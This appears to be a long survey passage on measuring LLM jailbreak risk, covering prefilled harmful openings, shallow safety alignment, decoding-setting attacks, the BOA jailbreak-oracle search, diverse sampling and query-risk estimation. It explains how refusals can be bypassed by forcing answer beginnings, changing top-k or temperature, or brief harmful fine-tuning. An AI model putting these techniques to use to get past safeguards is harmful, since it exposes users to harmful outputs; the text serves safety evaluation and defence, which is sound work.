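In format A, which this test used, guidance from the first token had produced a harmful rate of only 1.06% in LLaMA-2. With an agreeing opening already in place, the same kind of guidance nearly tripled the rate at which the model continued with a harmful answer. This suggests that much of the model's protection was in its first few tokens, where refusals were so probable that guidance could not change them. Some protection came later in the answer, because without guidance LLaMA-2 still recovered from the agreeing opening almost 90% of the time, in one case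 by finishing the agreeing sentence with advice to act with integrity.

Vicuna's guided answers were harmful about 71% of the time after the fixed opening, but at least 96% of the time when the opening was guided too. The fixed opening probably suits some requests badly, whereas the estimator could favour a different one for each request. A test with one fixed opening can therefore understate how easily a model can be led to give harmful answers.

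Wang and colleagues give two examples of continuations after a refusal but report no rate. In one, the supposed refusal is closer to a warning about consequences. In the other, the model clearly declines, and the guided text then contains an unrelated fragment, including a stray German word, before it turns to the harmful request. The examples show that a harmful continuation can exist after a refusal has begun, but not how common such continuations are or how probable they would be without guidance.

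### Does unreadable text mean that the model is safe?

Stronger guidance produced more harmful answers from LLaMA-2 up to a point, beyond which the text became incoherent. On one question, very strong guidance produced broken phrases that still amounted to a refusal. Wang and colleagues count the model as safe on such questions.

This does not follow, because the text can also become garbled when the estimator is wrong, even if there is a readable harmful answer to find. Suppose that the chatbot that must not reveal a novel's ending is choosing between a sensible word with a probability of 0.5 and a nonsensical one with a probability of 0.001. Neither leads to a spoiler, so both have a true harm value of zero, but the estimator mistakenly gives the nonsensical word 0.5. At a steering strength of $\lambda=5$, the error multiplies that word's weight by about 12, and the sensible word remains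 about 40 times as likely. At $\lambda=15$, the factor is about 1,800, and the nonsensical word becomes more than three times as likely as the sensible one. The output is then garbled, but the tester cannot tell from this whether the chatbot could have been steered into revealing the ending.

These errors also tend to compound. Once the answer contains a nonsensical word, the estimator scores a prefix unlike the fluent text it was trained on, so its next estimates will probably be worse.

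The study's own figures give a more direct reason to doubt that a failed search means there was no harmful answer to find. Answers that start with the fixed agreeing opening belong to the same tree of possible answers that guidance searched from the first token. If both tests used the same questions, at least 27% of those questions had a harmful answer in format A that guidance from the first token failed to find. These answers may have been very improbable, though, because nobody measured how likely LLaMA-2 was to write the opening unaided.

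A positive control would help show whether a breakdown in the text is evidence of safety. The tester would take questions that had already produced a harmful answer under repeated sampling and check whether guidance finds one before the text degenerates. If it usually does, then a breakdown on some other question is modest evidence of safety. If the text breaks down on these questions too, the tester has found the limit of the probe. Wang and colleagues did not run such a control, so it is best to treat the point at which text becomes unreadable as a measure of effort for one model paired with one estimator.

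### Shallow safety alignment

To find out why so much depends on the first few tokens, Qi and colleagues examined what safety training changes. They paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fed each answer, one token at a time, to a chat model and to the base model it was built from, and measured the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at every position. They did this for Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B.

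For both, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. A low divergence at a late position means that the chat model, given the beginning of a harmful answer, continues it much as the base model would. The divergence has to be measured on harmful answers to show this, because a low divergence on a refusal would be harmless and only mean that both models continue refusals in similar ways.

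In the novel example, say the chatbot opens with a plot summary half of the time before any training and reveals the ending in 90% of those answers, a risk of 45%. One kind of training cuts the chance of a plot summary to 0.1% but leaves the 90% unchanged. Another cuts the chance of a plot summary and the chance of revealing the ending after one to 3% each. Both bring the query risk down to 0.09%, so the two chatbots would look the same under ordinary sampling. But if someone else writes the opening of a plot summary, the first chatbot, which has shallow safety alignment, reveals the ending 90% of the time, and the second does so 3% of the time.

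Qi and colleagues checked this by supplying the beginnings of harmful answers for Llama-2-7B-Chat to continue. Without them, the model gave no harmful answers to the 330 instructions. With a beginning of a few tokens, the rate was 42.1%, and a beginning eight times as long raised it only to 57.0%, so most of the increase came from the first few tokens. Both rates are far above the 10.27% that Wang and colleagues measured for the same model after their agreeing opening. The two tests used different questions and judges. Qi and colleagues also gave each instruction the start of a real answer to it, while Wang and colleagues reused one general sentence.

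A model can also avoid giving harmful answers for shallow reasons. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues made its answers begin with one of five refusal phrases, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. In ordinary writing, a refusal is seldom followed by the help requested, and a base model learns this pattern. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than to start its answers with a refusal.

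Experiments that undo safety training also suggest that refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of an answer. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a small number of harmful examples, its probabilities shifted most at those tokens, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after a handful of updates. In a longer run, the rate reached 88.9% with ordinary fine-tuning but only 4.6% with a penalty that kept the first few tokens' probabilities close to their original values. The penalty should have helped much less if the model's safety had been spread evenly over the answer.

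A high KL divergence at the start of an answer could be due to the position or to the words that tend to occur there. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separates the two effects for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. It takes the divergence observed for each frequent token and subtracts the average divergence at the positions where that token occurs. For example, if a token's divergence is 1.0 nats at positions that average 0.4, the remaining 0.6 is attributed to the token. The averages of Qi and colleagues mix the two effects. Their tests with forced beginnings avoid this problem because they measure what the model does next, not how far its probabilities have moved.

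### Why training has little effect on later tokens

Developers rarely intend to protect only the beginning of an answer. Qi and colleagues think the usual training methods have this result because none of them accounts for how far into an answer the protection extends.

One method trains the model to imitate answers written by people. When people write answers to harmful requests for this training, they refuse from the first word. Writing half of a harmful answer and then breaking off with an apology would be unnatural, so the training examples almost never show the model how to recover from a bad start.

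Reinforcement learning from human feedback leaves a similar gap, though for a different reason. It scores answers that the model itself produces. Early in training, the model still produces some harmful answers, and their low scores push it towards refusals. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces the harmful beginnings from which it would have to recover, so it learns less about what to do after the first token. For example, if it starts a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the developers collect 50,000 of its answers to harmful requests, only about five of them can be used to correct what comes after a harmful beginning.

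This explanation also suggests a remedy, which is to supply the missing examples, and Qi and colleagues tried it with some success.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes shallow refusals to the gradient, the set of small corrections that each training example makes to a model's weights, rather than to the choice of examples. An early token influences the prediction of every token after it, so the weights behind it receive corrections from many positions, while a late token contributes only to the correction at its own position. The paper adds that corrections for late tokens weaken over their longer path through the context. This may be part of the explanation, but it applies to any text a model learns from left to right, so it does not by itself explain why refusals would be shallower than, say, a writing style that a model keeps up for pages.

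### Autoregressive consistency

Language models predict each token from the previous ones, so they tend to continue a text's topic, style and line of argument. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) call this autoregressive consistency. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, they argue that this useful tendency makes safety training shallow and makes harmful text persist once it has started.

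The argument about training is that a model learns little from a token it already predicts with high probability. Training on an example raises each token's logit in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gave that token. Before safety training, the first token of a refusal might have a probability of 0.02, so $1-p$ is 0.98. A token near the end might have a probability of 0.99 given everything before it, so $1-p$ is only 0.01. Practically all of the learning therefore goes into starting a refusal, because the model can already finish one.

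In the formal version, a base model is consistent on a set of texts if, for any small number $\epsilon$, there is a position $t_c$ after which the model gives every actual next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$. Lyu and colleagues prove that the later probabilities then respond only weakly to changes in the model's weights $\theta$:

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{:t})\big\|<C\sqrt{2\epsilon}\qquad\text{for }t>t_c,$$

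where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{:t}$ is the answer so far, and $C$ is an upper limit on how fast the logits can change with the weights. They extend this to repeated updates, both for imitation of written refusals and for a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The extension assumes that the total amount of training stays below a certain limit.

Real models meet the condition only loosely. Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probability that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each next token. For both kinds of response, the probability rose steeply after the first positions and then levelled off at around 0.5, not near 1. With $\epsilon=0.5$, the right-hand side of the inequality is $C$, a limit that holds for any softmax regardless of the probabilities, so the theorem guarantees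 no suppression at the measured averages. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge this and present the measurements as support for a softer version of the idea. An average of 0.5 can still include many tokens with probabilities near 1, and the model would learn almost nothing from those tokens.

So consistency is probably only part of the cause of shallow training. Qi and colleagues' explanation requires only that the training data contain hardly any answers that start harmfully and then recover, regardless of how predictable refusals are.

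The consistency account adds most by predicting that harmful text could take hold at many points in an answer, not only at the beginning, because models simply carry on as the text has begun. To test this, Lyu and colleagues let an answer start as a refusal, inserted a short harmful passage at a random point, and had the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it produced harmful answers more than 75% of the time, and longer passages generally raised that rate. Wang and colleagues gave two examples but no such rate. However, the test by Lyu and colleagues was harsher, because the testers wrote the harmful passage themselves instead of choosing among the model's own likely tokens.

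Starting an answer with a refusal offered hardly any protection against a harmful passage placed after it. Lyu and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat some additional training on ordinary refusals and tested it with the passage in both positions. Depending on the passage's length, the model failed 76.6% to 85.8% of the time when the passage came after part of a refusal, and 75.3% to 84.3% of the time when it opened the answer. A version trained to recover from harmful openings did much better with those (3.8% to 20.9%) than with passages in the middle of a refusal (18.4% to 34.3%), because it had learned to recover mainly at the position used in its training.

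These percentages are harm values, not query risks. They apply only once the prefix contains harmful text, and a model that samples normally may almost never write such a prefix after it has started to refuse. If the chance of drifting into a harmful passage during a refusal is one in a million, a failure rate of 80% afterwards adds less than one in a million to the query risk. However, someone who can write into the model's answer or steer its decoding can produce such a prefix deliberately. The rates also depend on the set-up. Qi and colleagues found a rate of at most 57.0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat after harmful beginnings, on the same set of instructions, so comparisons are safest within a single study.

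### Do newer models show the same pattern?

Most of the token-by-token evidence comes from Llama-2 and the first Gemma models, and the overall safety of models has changed since then. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares thirteen families of models under a range of attacks. GPT-OSS, Qwen3-Next and Gemma 3 were the safest, and Qwen3-Next was much safer than the earlier Qwen3 and Qwen2.5. But three models released in the summer and autumn of 2025 did worse than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was more than a year older. The comparison does not measure where in an answer the failures occur, and this cannot be inferred from overall rates, for the same reason that ordinary sampling could not distinguish the two novel chatbots.

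*ShallowDefend* tests how position in the answer affects refusal, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Its prompt asks the model to state a decision to comply or refuse before it replies. When the testers filled in a refusal as the decision, both models replied safely in all 104 test conversations, even without training beyond what their developers had given them. This resembles what Qi and colleagues saw when they started base models' answers with a refusal. The testers then kept the decision to refuse but also wrote the first few tokens of a harmful reply. A handful of tokens removed most of the safety, and longer beginnings made little further difference, which the paper calls "textbook shallow". After additional safety training, Llama could be given considerably longer harmful beginnings before its safety failed, but Qwen3 improved only slightly.

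The same work includes a small piece of evidence that does not depend on anyone writing into the answer. The testers sampled 1,248 answers from Llama-3.1 under varied decoding settings, again with no additional training. In a few answers, chance led to an early decision to comply where the model would normally refuse. About two-thirds of those answers were harmful, compared with practically none of the answers with a decision to refuse, so the rest of the answer usually followed the early decision.

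*ShallowDefend* also reports KL divergences by position, but its "base" is a chat model with safety training. The original measurement compared a chat model with a base model without safety training, so the newer figures neither confirm nor contradict it.

The exception to the pattern is the training method in *SAVeR²*, which changes token probabilities little on general requests but changes them for later tokens as well on safety-related ones. This rules out the simplest form of shallowness, in which training leaves the later probabilities unchanged. It does not show that the model would recover from a harmful beginning, because divergence measures how much the probabilities changed, not in which direction. A model that had only learned to reason about safety requests at greater length, or in a different tone, would also produce a high divergence. Tests with forced beginnings show directly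 whether the model recovers.

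## Can a harmful answer be found among a model's likely outputs?

A test with a forced beginning shows what a model does once someone else has written part of its answer. It doesn't show whether any harmful answer is reasonably likely when the model picks every token itself. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) raised this question in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*. They showed that changing only the decoding settings could break the refusals of open-weight models, and suggested that safety training may fit the default settings too closely. Their evidence came from sampled answers. Lin and colleagues instead ask a yes-or-no question, whether a reasonably likely harmful answer exists.

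### The jailbreak oracle problem

In computer science, an oracle is an imagined device that always answers one type of question correctly. The jailbreak oracle takes a model $M$, a prompt $p$, a decoding strategy $D$, a judge $J$ and a likelihood threshold $\tau$. It answers yes if there is at least one answer $r$ for which

$$\Pr_D[r\mid M,p]\ge\tau(|r|)\quad\text{and}\quad J(p,r)=1,$$

where $|r|$ is the length of the answer in tokens and $J(p,r)=1$ means that the judge counts it as harmful. The threshold is the length-dependent one described earlier:

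$$\tau(n)=\varepsilon\times L_n,\qquad L_n=\mathbb{E}\big[\Pr_D(r_{1:n}\mid M,p)\big].$$

Here $r_{1:n}$ is the first $n$ tokens of an answer, $L_n$ is the average probability of the first $n$ tokens across the model's normal answers with at least $n$ tokens, and $\varepsilon$ is the factor the tester chooses.

Every answer in the drinks tree has two tokens. $L_2$ is the sum of the squared path probabilities, about 0.223, because sampling picks each path in proportion to its probability. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the threshold is 0.045, so iced tea (0.07) counts but iced coffee (0.03) does not. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, both count.

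Lin and colleagues mostly use $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$ and describe it as covering harmful answers that may appear once in 10,000 generations. This does not follow from their definition, because $\varepsilon$ is relative rather than an absolute probability. If each token of a typical answer had a probability of 0.8, $L_{20}$ would be about 0.012, and the threshold for a 20-token answer would be roughly one in 870,000. For 200 tokens it would be about $4\times10^{-24}$.

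Lin and colleagues also departed from the definition by estimating $L_n$ from answers to harmless prompts rather than answers to the prompt under test. Refusals tend to be uniform, so each one is fairly probable, while answers to ordinary questions vary a lot. Using harmless prompts therefore probably set the threshold lower than the definition would and let the search reach rarer answers.

### Sampling first, then searching

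Lin and colleagues built a program called BOA to search a model's likely outputs for harmful answers. It first samples a few complete answers in the ordinary way, because on some prompts harmful answers are common enough to appear in these samples, and a more elaborate search would waste computing time. On other prompts, further sampling soon becomes inefficient because most samples repeat the same few refusals.

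BOA then builds answers piece by piece. It keeps a queue of unfinished answers, scores each by how promising its continuations look, and always extends the one with the highest score. The scores work much like harm values, except that they set the order of exploration without changing the model's probabilities. This order would not affect the outcome if time were unlimited, but it makes a large difference with ten minutes per prompt. BOA moves answers that begin as refusals to the back of the queue but doesn't discard them, because a model sometimes refuses and then helps anyway.

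One harmful answer with a probability above the threshold is enough to show that the model's likely outputs include one. Anyone can check it by reading it and recomputing its probability, though the judge can still be wrong. A search that finds none rules out harmful answers only among the outputs it covered. If time runs out before the queue is empty, the remaining outputs could still include one.

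Even when BOA empties its queue, it has covered slightly less than the definition includes. BOA drops an unfinished answer as soon as its probability falls below the threshold for its current length, but the definition only requires the finished answer to pass. For example, if the threshold is 0.005 after one token and 0.0001 after ten, an answer whose first token has a probability of 0.001 and whose other nine are almost certain will finish at about 0.001. This is well above the ten-token threshold, but BOA drops the answer at the first token. Many harmful answers probably have a rare opening followed by predictable text, because models readily continue what they have begun.

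### Eight models, 128 prompts

Lin and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on 128 harmful prompts from 11 categories. They used each model's usual decoding settings, $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$ and a limit of ten minutes per prompt. They compared BOA with repeated sampling that processed the same number of tokens, and with beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial answers at each step. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which each method found a harmful answer.

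| Model | Repeated sampling | Beam search | BOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 (7B) | 91.4% | 84.4% | 95.3% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 3.9% | 3.1% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 11.7% | 14.1% | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 10.9% | 9.4% | 13.3% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 32.0% | 32.8% | 34.4% |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 14.1% | 14.8% | 21.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 14.1% | 11.7% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 4.7% | 3.1% | 7.8% |

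BOA did best on every model. Lin and colleagues report its advantage over sampling as a relative gain, which reaches 106.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. That is a gain of 16 prompts, and the gain for each of the other models is between three and nine. A difference of three prompts out of 128 could easily be luck.

In an appendix, Lin and colleagues report discovery rates of 35% to 70% for Llama 2 7B, depending on which judge guided the search, compared with 7.0% in the main results. They do not explain the difference. Most of the appendix figures are multiples of 5%, which suggests they come from a separate test on about 20 prompts.

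For Llama 3.1 8B, BOA found harmful answers to 31 prompts, ran out of time on 89, and finished the search without finding any on eight. For the 70B version, the figures are 17, 53 and 58. Because the unfinished searches might have missed harmful answers, the share of prompts with one within BOA's reach could be anywhere from 24% to 94% for the smaller model and from 13% to 55% for the larger. These ranges overlap, even though the smaller model looks worse in the table.

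The difference in timeouts comes largely from the size of the two search trees. The 8B model averaged 2.33 candidate tokens per step, and its refusals ran to about 23 tokens. The 70B model averaged 1.77 candidates, with refusals of about 12 tokens. A tree that branches 2.33 ways for 23 steps has about 280 million paths, while one that branches 1.77 ways for 12 steps has fewer than a thousand. It is therefore much easier to rule out a harmful answer among a model's likely outputs when its refusals are short and vary little in wording.

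Lin and colleagues also varied the threshold for Llama 3.1 8B. At $\varepsilon=1$, where a harmful answer must be at least as probable as the average answer of its length, BOA found one for 12.5% of the prompts. At $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$, it found one for 31.3%. All of these rates are minimums, and a lower threshold also gives BOA more branches to search in the same ten minutes.

They then ran the search on prompts that existing attack methods had rewritten to get past refusals. On Qwen 3, greedy decoding gave harmful answers to 13.3% of these prompts, and BOA found them for 46.9%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 25.0% and 39.1%. Attack researchers who look only at the greedy answer therefore miss many prompts that can produce harmful answers. On Qwen 3, BOA found harmful answers for a larger share of the plain requests (21.1%) than greedy decoding did for the rewritten ones.

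### Top-k and top-p

The rates in the table depend on the decoding settings. Llama 3.1 8B failed on 24% of the prompts with its default top-p sampling. When Lin and colleagues switched it to top-k sampling, BOA found a harmful answer for more than 90% of the prompts at all three values of $k$ they tried, even $k = 5$.

This is because the two rules treat a confident model differently. Suppose the first token of a refusal has a probability of 0.97. Top-p sampling with $p=0.9$ keeps only that token, so the model has to start refusing. Top-k sampling with $k=5$ also keeps the next four tokens, however improbable they are. The same happens at the second and third tokens. Top-p results therefore show how strongly safety training has concentrated probability on refusals, while top-k results also reveal less likely alternatives.

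The 90% measures how often the search could find a harmful answer among Llama's likely outputs. It does not mean that Llama usually gives harmful answers under top-k sampling, since tokens that top-k keeps can still be rare. The threshold also differed slightly between the two tests because $L_n$ depends on the decoding strategy, and some of the gap may come from that difference.

Top-k sampling does not reveal many harmful answers in every model, however. Lin and colleagues tested a model trained with latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb a model's internal activations while teaching it to stay safe. BOA found no harmful answers under its default settings and found them for only three of the 128 prompts under top-k. Training can apparently reduce the number of harmful side branches.

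### Fewer but more varied answers

BOA stops at the first harmful answer, which is enough to show that one exists, but a developer who wants to repair the model needs to see several kinds of failure. Drawing a thousand ordinary samples is a poor way to find them because most are near-copies of one refusal. Hajra and colleagues propose a method for this called progressive diverse population sampling.

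The program starts with 1,024 short beginnings of answers. From these it selects a smaller set that scores well on both the texts' probability under the model and their differences in meaning. It extends the selected texts, selects again, and repeats this until 16 or 64 complete answers remain. It measures difference in meaning by the average distance between pairs of texts, computed from the model's hidden states. Finding the best possible subset would take too long, so the program adds one text at a time, which provably achieves at least half of the best possible score.

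Hajra and colleagues select answers that differ from one another, without scoring them for harm. Their method relies on refusals being similar, so a rule that avoids repetition will keep few refusals and more of everything else. When they plotted 1,024 answers by Llama-2-13B to each of three prompts, the harmful answers mostly formed clusters separate from the refusals. They say that using a harm score might have raised the success rate, but a search guided by a judge tends to miss failures that the judge does not detect.

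The tests covered two Llama-2 models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B, with 100 prompts from each of four collections. A prompt counted as a failure if any of the answers was harmful. The baselines were ordinary sampling with the same number of complete answers, and diverse beam search, a version of beam search that penalises similar wording. Averaged over the 16 combinations of model and collection, the failure rates were:

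| Complete answers per prompt | Diverse sampling | Ordinary sampling | Diverse beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 83% | 45% | 43% |
| 64 | 96% | 70% | 61% |

Hajra and colleagues also generated 1,024 complete answers per prompt by ordinary sampling, as an upper limit. With 64 answers, diverse sampling reached at least 97% of that limit's failure rate in every combination, so people would have one-sixteenth as many answers to read. It still used between 8% and 29% of the computation because it has to write 1,024 beginnings. On two of the collections, diverse sampling found failures for more Llama-2-7B prompts than the 1,024 ordinary samples did, so the upper limit was not a strict one.

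The two studies got very different results for Llama 2 7B. BOA found harmful answers for 7.0% of its prompts, while Hajra and colleagues, using 64 diverse answers, found them for 93% of theirs, on a collection that Lin and colleagues also drew on. The studies used different judges, but their sampling settings probably explain a good part of the gap. Hajra and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and discarded no tokens, while Lin and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and top-p at 0.9. If a refusal's first token has a probability of 0.99 and the only other option has 0.01, a temperature of 0.6 cuts the second probability to about 0.0005, and top-p at 0.9 then removes that option.

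### What does temperature do?

At a temperature of 2, the same probability of 0.01 rises to 0.09. Higher temperatures should therefore make harmful answers easier to find, and in several experiments they did. Hajra and colleagues sampled 64 answers per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B and found that the failure rate rose steadily with temperature on all four collections, and that it also rose with top-p.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found a seemingly opposite result, with full compliance least common at the highest temperature tested. He ran 876 harmful requests through four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures, and had a judge label every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. At temperature 1.0, only 3.0% of answers fully complied. But the answers were less consistent than at temperature 0, with the label changing between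 runs for an average of 19.4% of requests, up from 7.8%.

The share of answers that comply with harmful prompts can fall while more prompts fail at least once. Suppose a model answers two harmful prompts five times each. At a low temperature, it might comply with one prompt every time and refuse the other every time, so half of its answers comply. At a high temperature, it might comply once with each, so only a fifth of its answers comply, but both prompts have produced a failure. Hajra and colleagues counted prompts with any failure among 64 answers, whereas Larsen's 3.0% is a share of all answers.

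Larsen's second explanation is that some high-temperature text is too muddled to count as compliance. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, saw this effect when they drew 1,000 answers per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B at a range of temperatures. The share of prompts with at least one harmful answer peaked near a temperature of 1.0. It was lower at low temperatures because the model tended to refuse, and it fell sharply at higher ones as the text became incoherent.

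The location of the peak depends on the other decoding settings. Newer truncation rules discard more tokens when the model is confident and fewer when it is not, which keeps text readable at temperatures that would otherwise make it incoherent. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) used such rules to test seven models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-12B, at a temperature of 2. On average, a model still gave a coherent refusal to 91.9% of the prompts it had refused under greedy decoding. When ten answers were sampled for each of these prompts, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, produced at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal. The paper's main subject is a repair that keeps the greedy refusal.

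If every prompt had had the same 8.1% chance of losing its refusal, ten draws would have affected 57% of them. The observed shares are lower, partly because some of the lost refusals were incoherent text, and probably also because the same minority of prompts lost their refusals repeatedly. Larsen found a similar concentration in Llama 3.1 8B, which gave unstable answers to 89% of the requests that his keyword sorting classed as being for copyrighted text and to none of those it classed as being about self-harm. Half of the original prompts used by Howard and colleagues were ones that a model ought to answer, so some of the lost refusals may have been improvements. Their figures are therefore not rates of harm.

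There is little evidence for reasoning models. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the sampling settings of two small DeepSeek-R1 models. Failures to refuse generally rose with temperature, top-p and top-k. Temperature had the largest effect, and on the harder of two prompt collections failures rose steeply above 0.8. Both models had already received the paper's proposed safety training, so these results are weak evidence of how the original models would respond. Whether a model reasons at all seems to matter far more than these settings. Before the safety training, the 7B model failed on 70.9% of one collection with its written reasoning switched on and 3.1% with it off.

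### From one setting to another

When two settings differ only in how many tokens they discard, every token sequence that is possible under the stricter setting, such as $k=5$, is also possible under the looser one, such as $k=20$. A harmful answer found under the stricter setting therefore remains possible under the looser one, and if a complete search finds no harmful answer of any probability under the looser setting, there is none under the stricter one either. A search limited to answers above a probability threshold gives a weaker assurance, because discarding tokens raises the probabilities of those that are left. Top-p at 0.9 can raise them by a factor of up to 1/0.9 per token, or about eightfold over 20 tokens, so an answer just below the threshold without truncation could end up above it.

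Failure rates do not carry over from one set of decoding settings to another. Lin and colleagues identify 30 prompts on which Llama 3.1 8B seemed safe under its default settings but failed under every alternative they tried. They read this as support for the suggestion by Huang and colleagues that safety training overfits to the defaults. That may be right, but BOA completed only eight searches at the defaults without finding a harmful answer from this model. It therefore ran out of time on at least 22 of the 30 prompts, and some of those may have harmful answers at the default settings too. A simpler possible explanation is that the defaults combine a low temperature with top-p truncation, which together suppress rare answers however the model was trained.

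A model's output can vary between runs even with greedy decoding, which should give the same text every time and so make the oracle's question trivial. In Larsen's tests, Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text in all five greedy runs for 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%. The variation probably comes from tiny rounding differences when a processor handles many requests at once. It rarely changed the verdict for Llama. One greedy run agreed with the majority of five 98.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% at a temperature of 1.0. But a majority is the wrong measure of whether a harmful answer exists, since four refusals out of five still leave one answer that could be harmful.

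The number of answers sampled per prompt is also a setting. Under one type of attack, Beyer and colleagues found Gemma 3 1B more robust than Llama 3.1 8B when they sampled one answer, but less robust when they sampled 50. A company that runs its own chatbot can fix the temperature, the truncation and the number of retries, and test the model with those settings. If a developer publishes a model's weights, whoever runs the model chooses the settings, so a score measured at the defaults covers only one of the possible configurations.

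## How probable is a harmful answer when no one steers the model?

A search for individually likely harmful answers can find none even when the model gives harmful answers fairly often. Suppose a model has 1,000 possible harmful answers to a prompt, each with a probability of $10^{-6}$. A search that finds every answer with a probability above $10^{-5}$ would miss all of them, although their combined probability is $10^{-3}$.

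That combined probability is the query risk. In symbols, for a prompt $x$,

$$\rho(x)=\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,r(y),$$

where $y$ runs over all complete answers, $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability of each under the model's ordinary decoding settings, and $r(y)$ is the judge's 0-or-1 harm score. Steering plays no part in the definition. A tester who steers a model into harmful answers on 90% of attempts has not yet learned whether the unsteered model gives them once in ten attempts or once in a billion.

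### Ten thousand answers to the same question

The direct way to measure query risk is to ask the same question many times and count the harmful answers. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 answers to each of their 313 harmful queries from each of five open-weight models at a temperature of 1, more than 15 million answers in all. The table gives the percentage of queries with a harmful greedy answer and the percentage with at least one harmful answer among the 10,000.

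| Model | Greedy answer | At least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B failed on five queries, Phi-4 on three and Olmo-3-7B on one. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. With 10,000 samples per query, the counts rose to about 232, 85 and 56, showing much larger gaps between the models.

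The reversal between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B beyond about 1,000 samples per query probably reflects how each model's risk is spread over the queries. The same effect can make a model look worse after many samples even though its average query risk is lower. Suppose model X has a query risk of 0.01 on 10% of the queries, model Y has a query risk of 0.0005 on 50%, and both have no risk on their other queries. After 100 samples per query, X has failed at least once on about 6.3% of the queries and Y on 2.4%. After 10,000, X has failed on 10% and Y on almost 50%. Y looks five times worse by this count, but its average query risk is 0.00025, compared with 0.001 for X, so X will give four times as many harmful answers if users send every query equally often. The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is likewise the share of queries on which it failed at least once, which can be high even if it fails very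 rarely on each.

Because a query counts as a failure if any of its 10,000 answers is flagged, the judge also has 10,000 chances per query to make a mistake. If a model always refused and the judge wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, 63% of the queries would still have at least one flagged answer. The judge must have been more accurate than that on Olmo's answers, because it flagged only 17.9% of the queries. If all of those flags were errors, spread evenly over the queries, its error rate would have been about one in 50,000. It may still have made more errors on the other models' refusals.

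### What counting cannot measure

Even 10,000 samples are too few to estimate small risks precisely. If a query has risk $\rho$, counting harmful answers in $N$ samples gives a typical relative error of about $1/\sqrt{N\rho}$. With a risk of $10^{-4}$ and 10,000 samples, the error is as large as the risk. Reducing the error to 10% would take a million samples for that one query.

If ten of the 10,000 answers are harmful, the estimate is $10^{-3}$, with a 95% confidence interval from about $4.8\times10^{-4}$ to $1.8\times10^{-3}$. (Angell and colleagues give the same example but print the upper limit ten times too small.) If none are harmful, the tester can be 95% confident only that the query risk is below about $3\times10^{-4}$. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that when a probability is well below $1/N$, where $N$ is the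 number of samples, the count is almost always zero, so the tester can't use it to tell $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling takes the answers from a different model, the proposal model, which gives harmful answers more often. It then corrects for the difference. If $q(y)$ is the proposal model's probability of an answer, multiplying and dividing by $q(y)$ gives

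$$\rho=\sum_y P(y)\,r(y)=\sum_y q(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{q(y)}\,r(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[w(y)\,r(y)\big],\qquad w(y)=\frac{P(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The tester samples answers from the proposal model, gives each harmful answer the weight $w$ and each harmless one zero, and averages these values. A harmful answer that the proposal model writes 50 times as often as the original model does counts for one-fiftieth each time it appears. The average is correct in expectation for any proposal model that gives every possible harmful answer some probability, but the number of samples needed for a stable result depends heavily on the choice of proposal model.

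In the earlier choice among tokens A, B and C, the risk of revealing the novel's ending was 0.0209. In the ideal proposal, each token's probability is its original probability times its harm value, divided by 0.0209.

| Token | Original probability | Harm value | Ideal proposal | Weight | Weight × harm value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 20.9 | 0.0209 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.209 | 0.0209 |
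| C | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.035 | 0.0209 |

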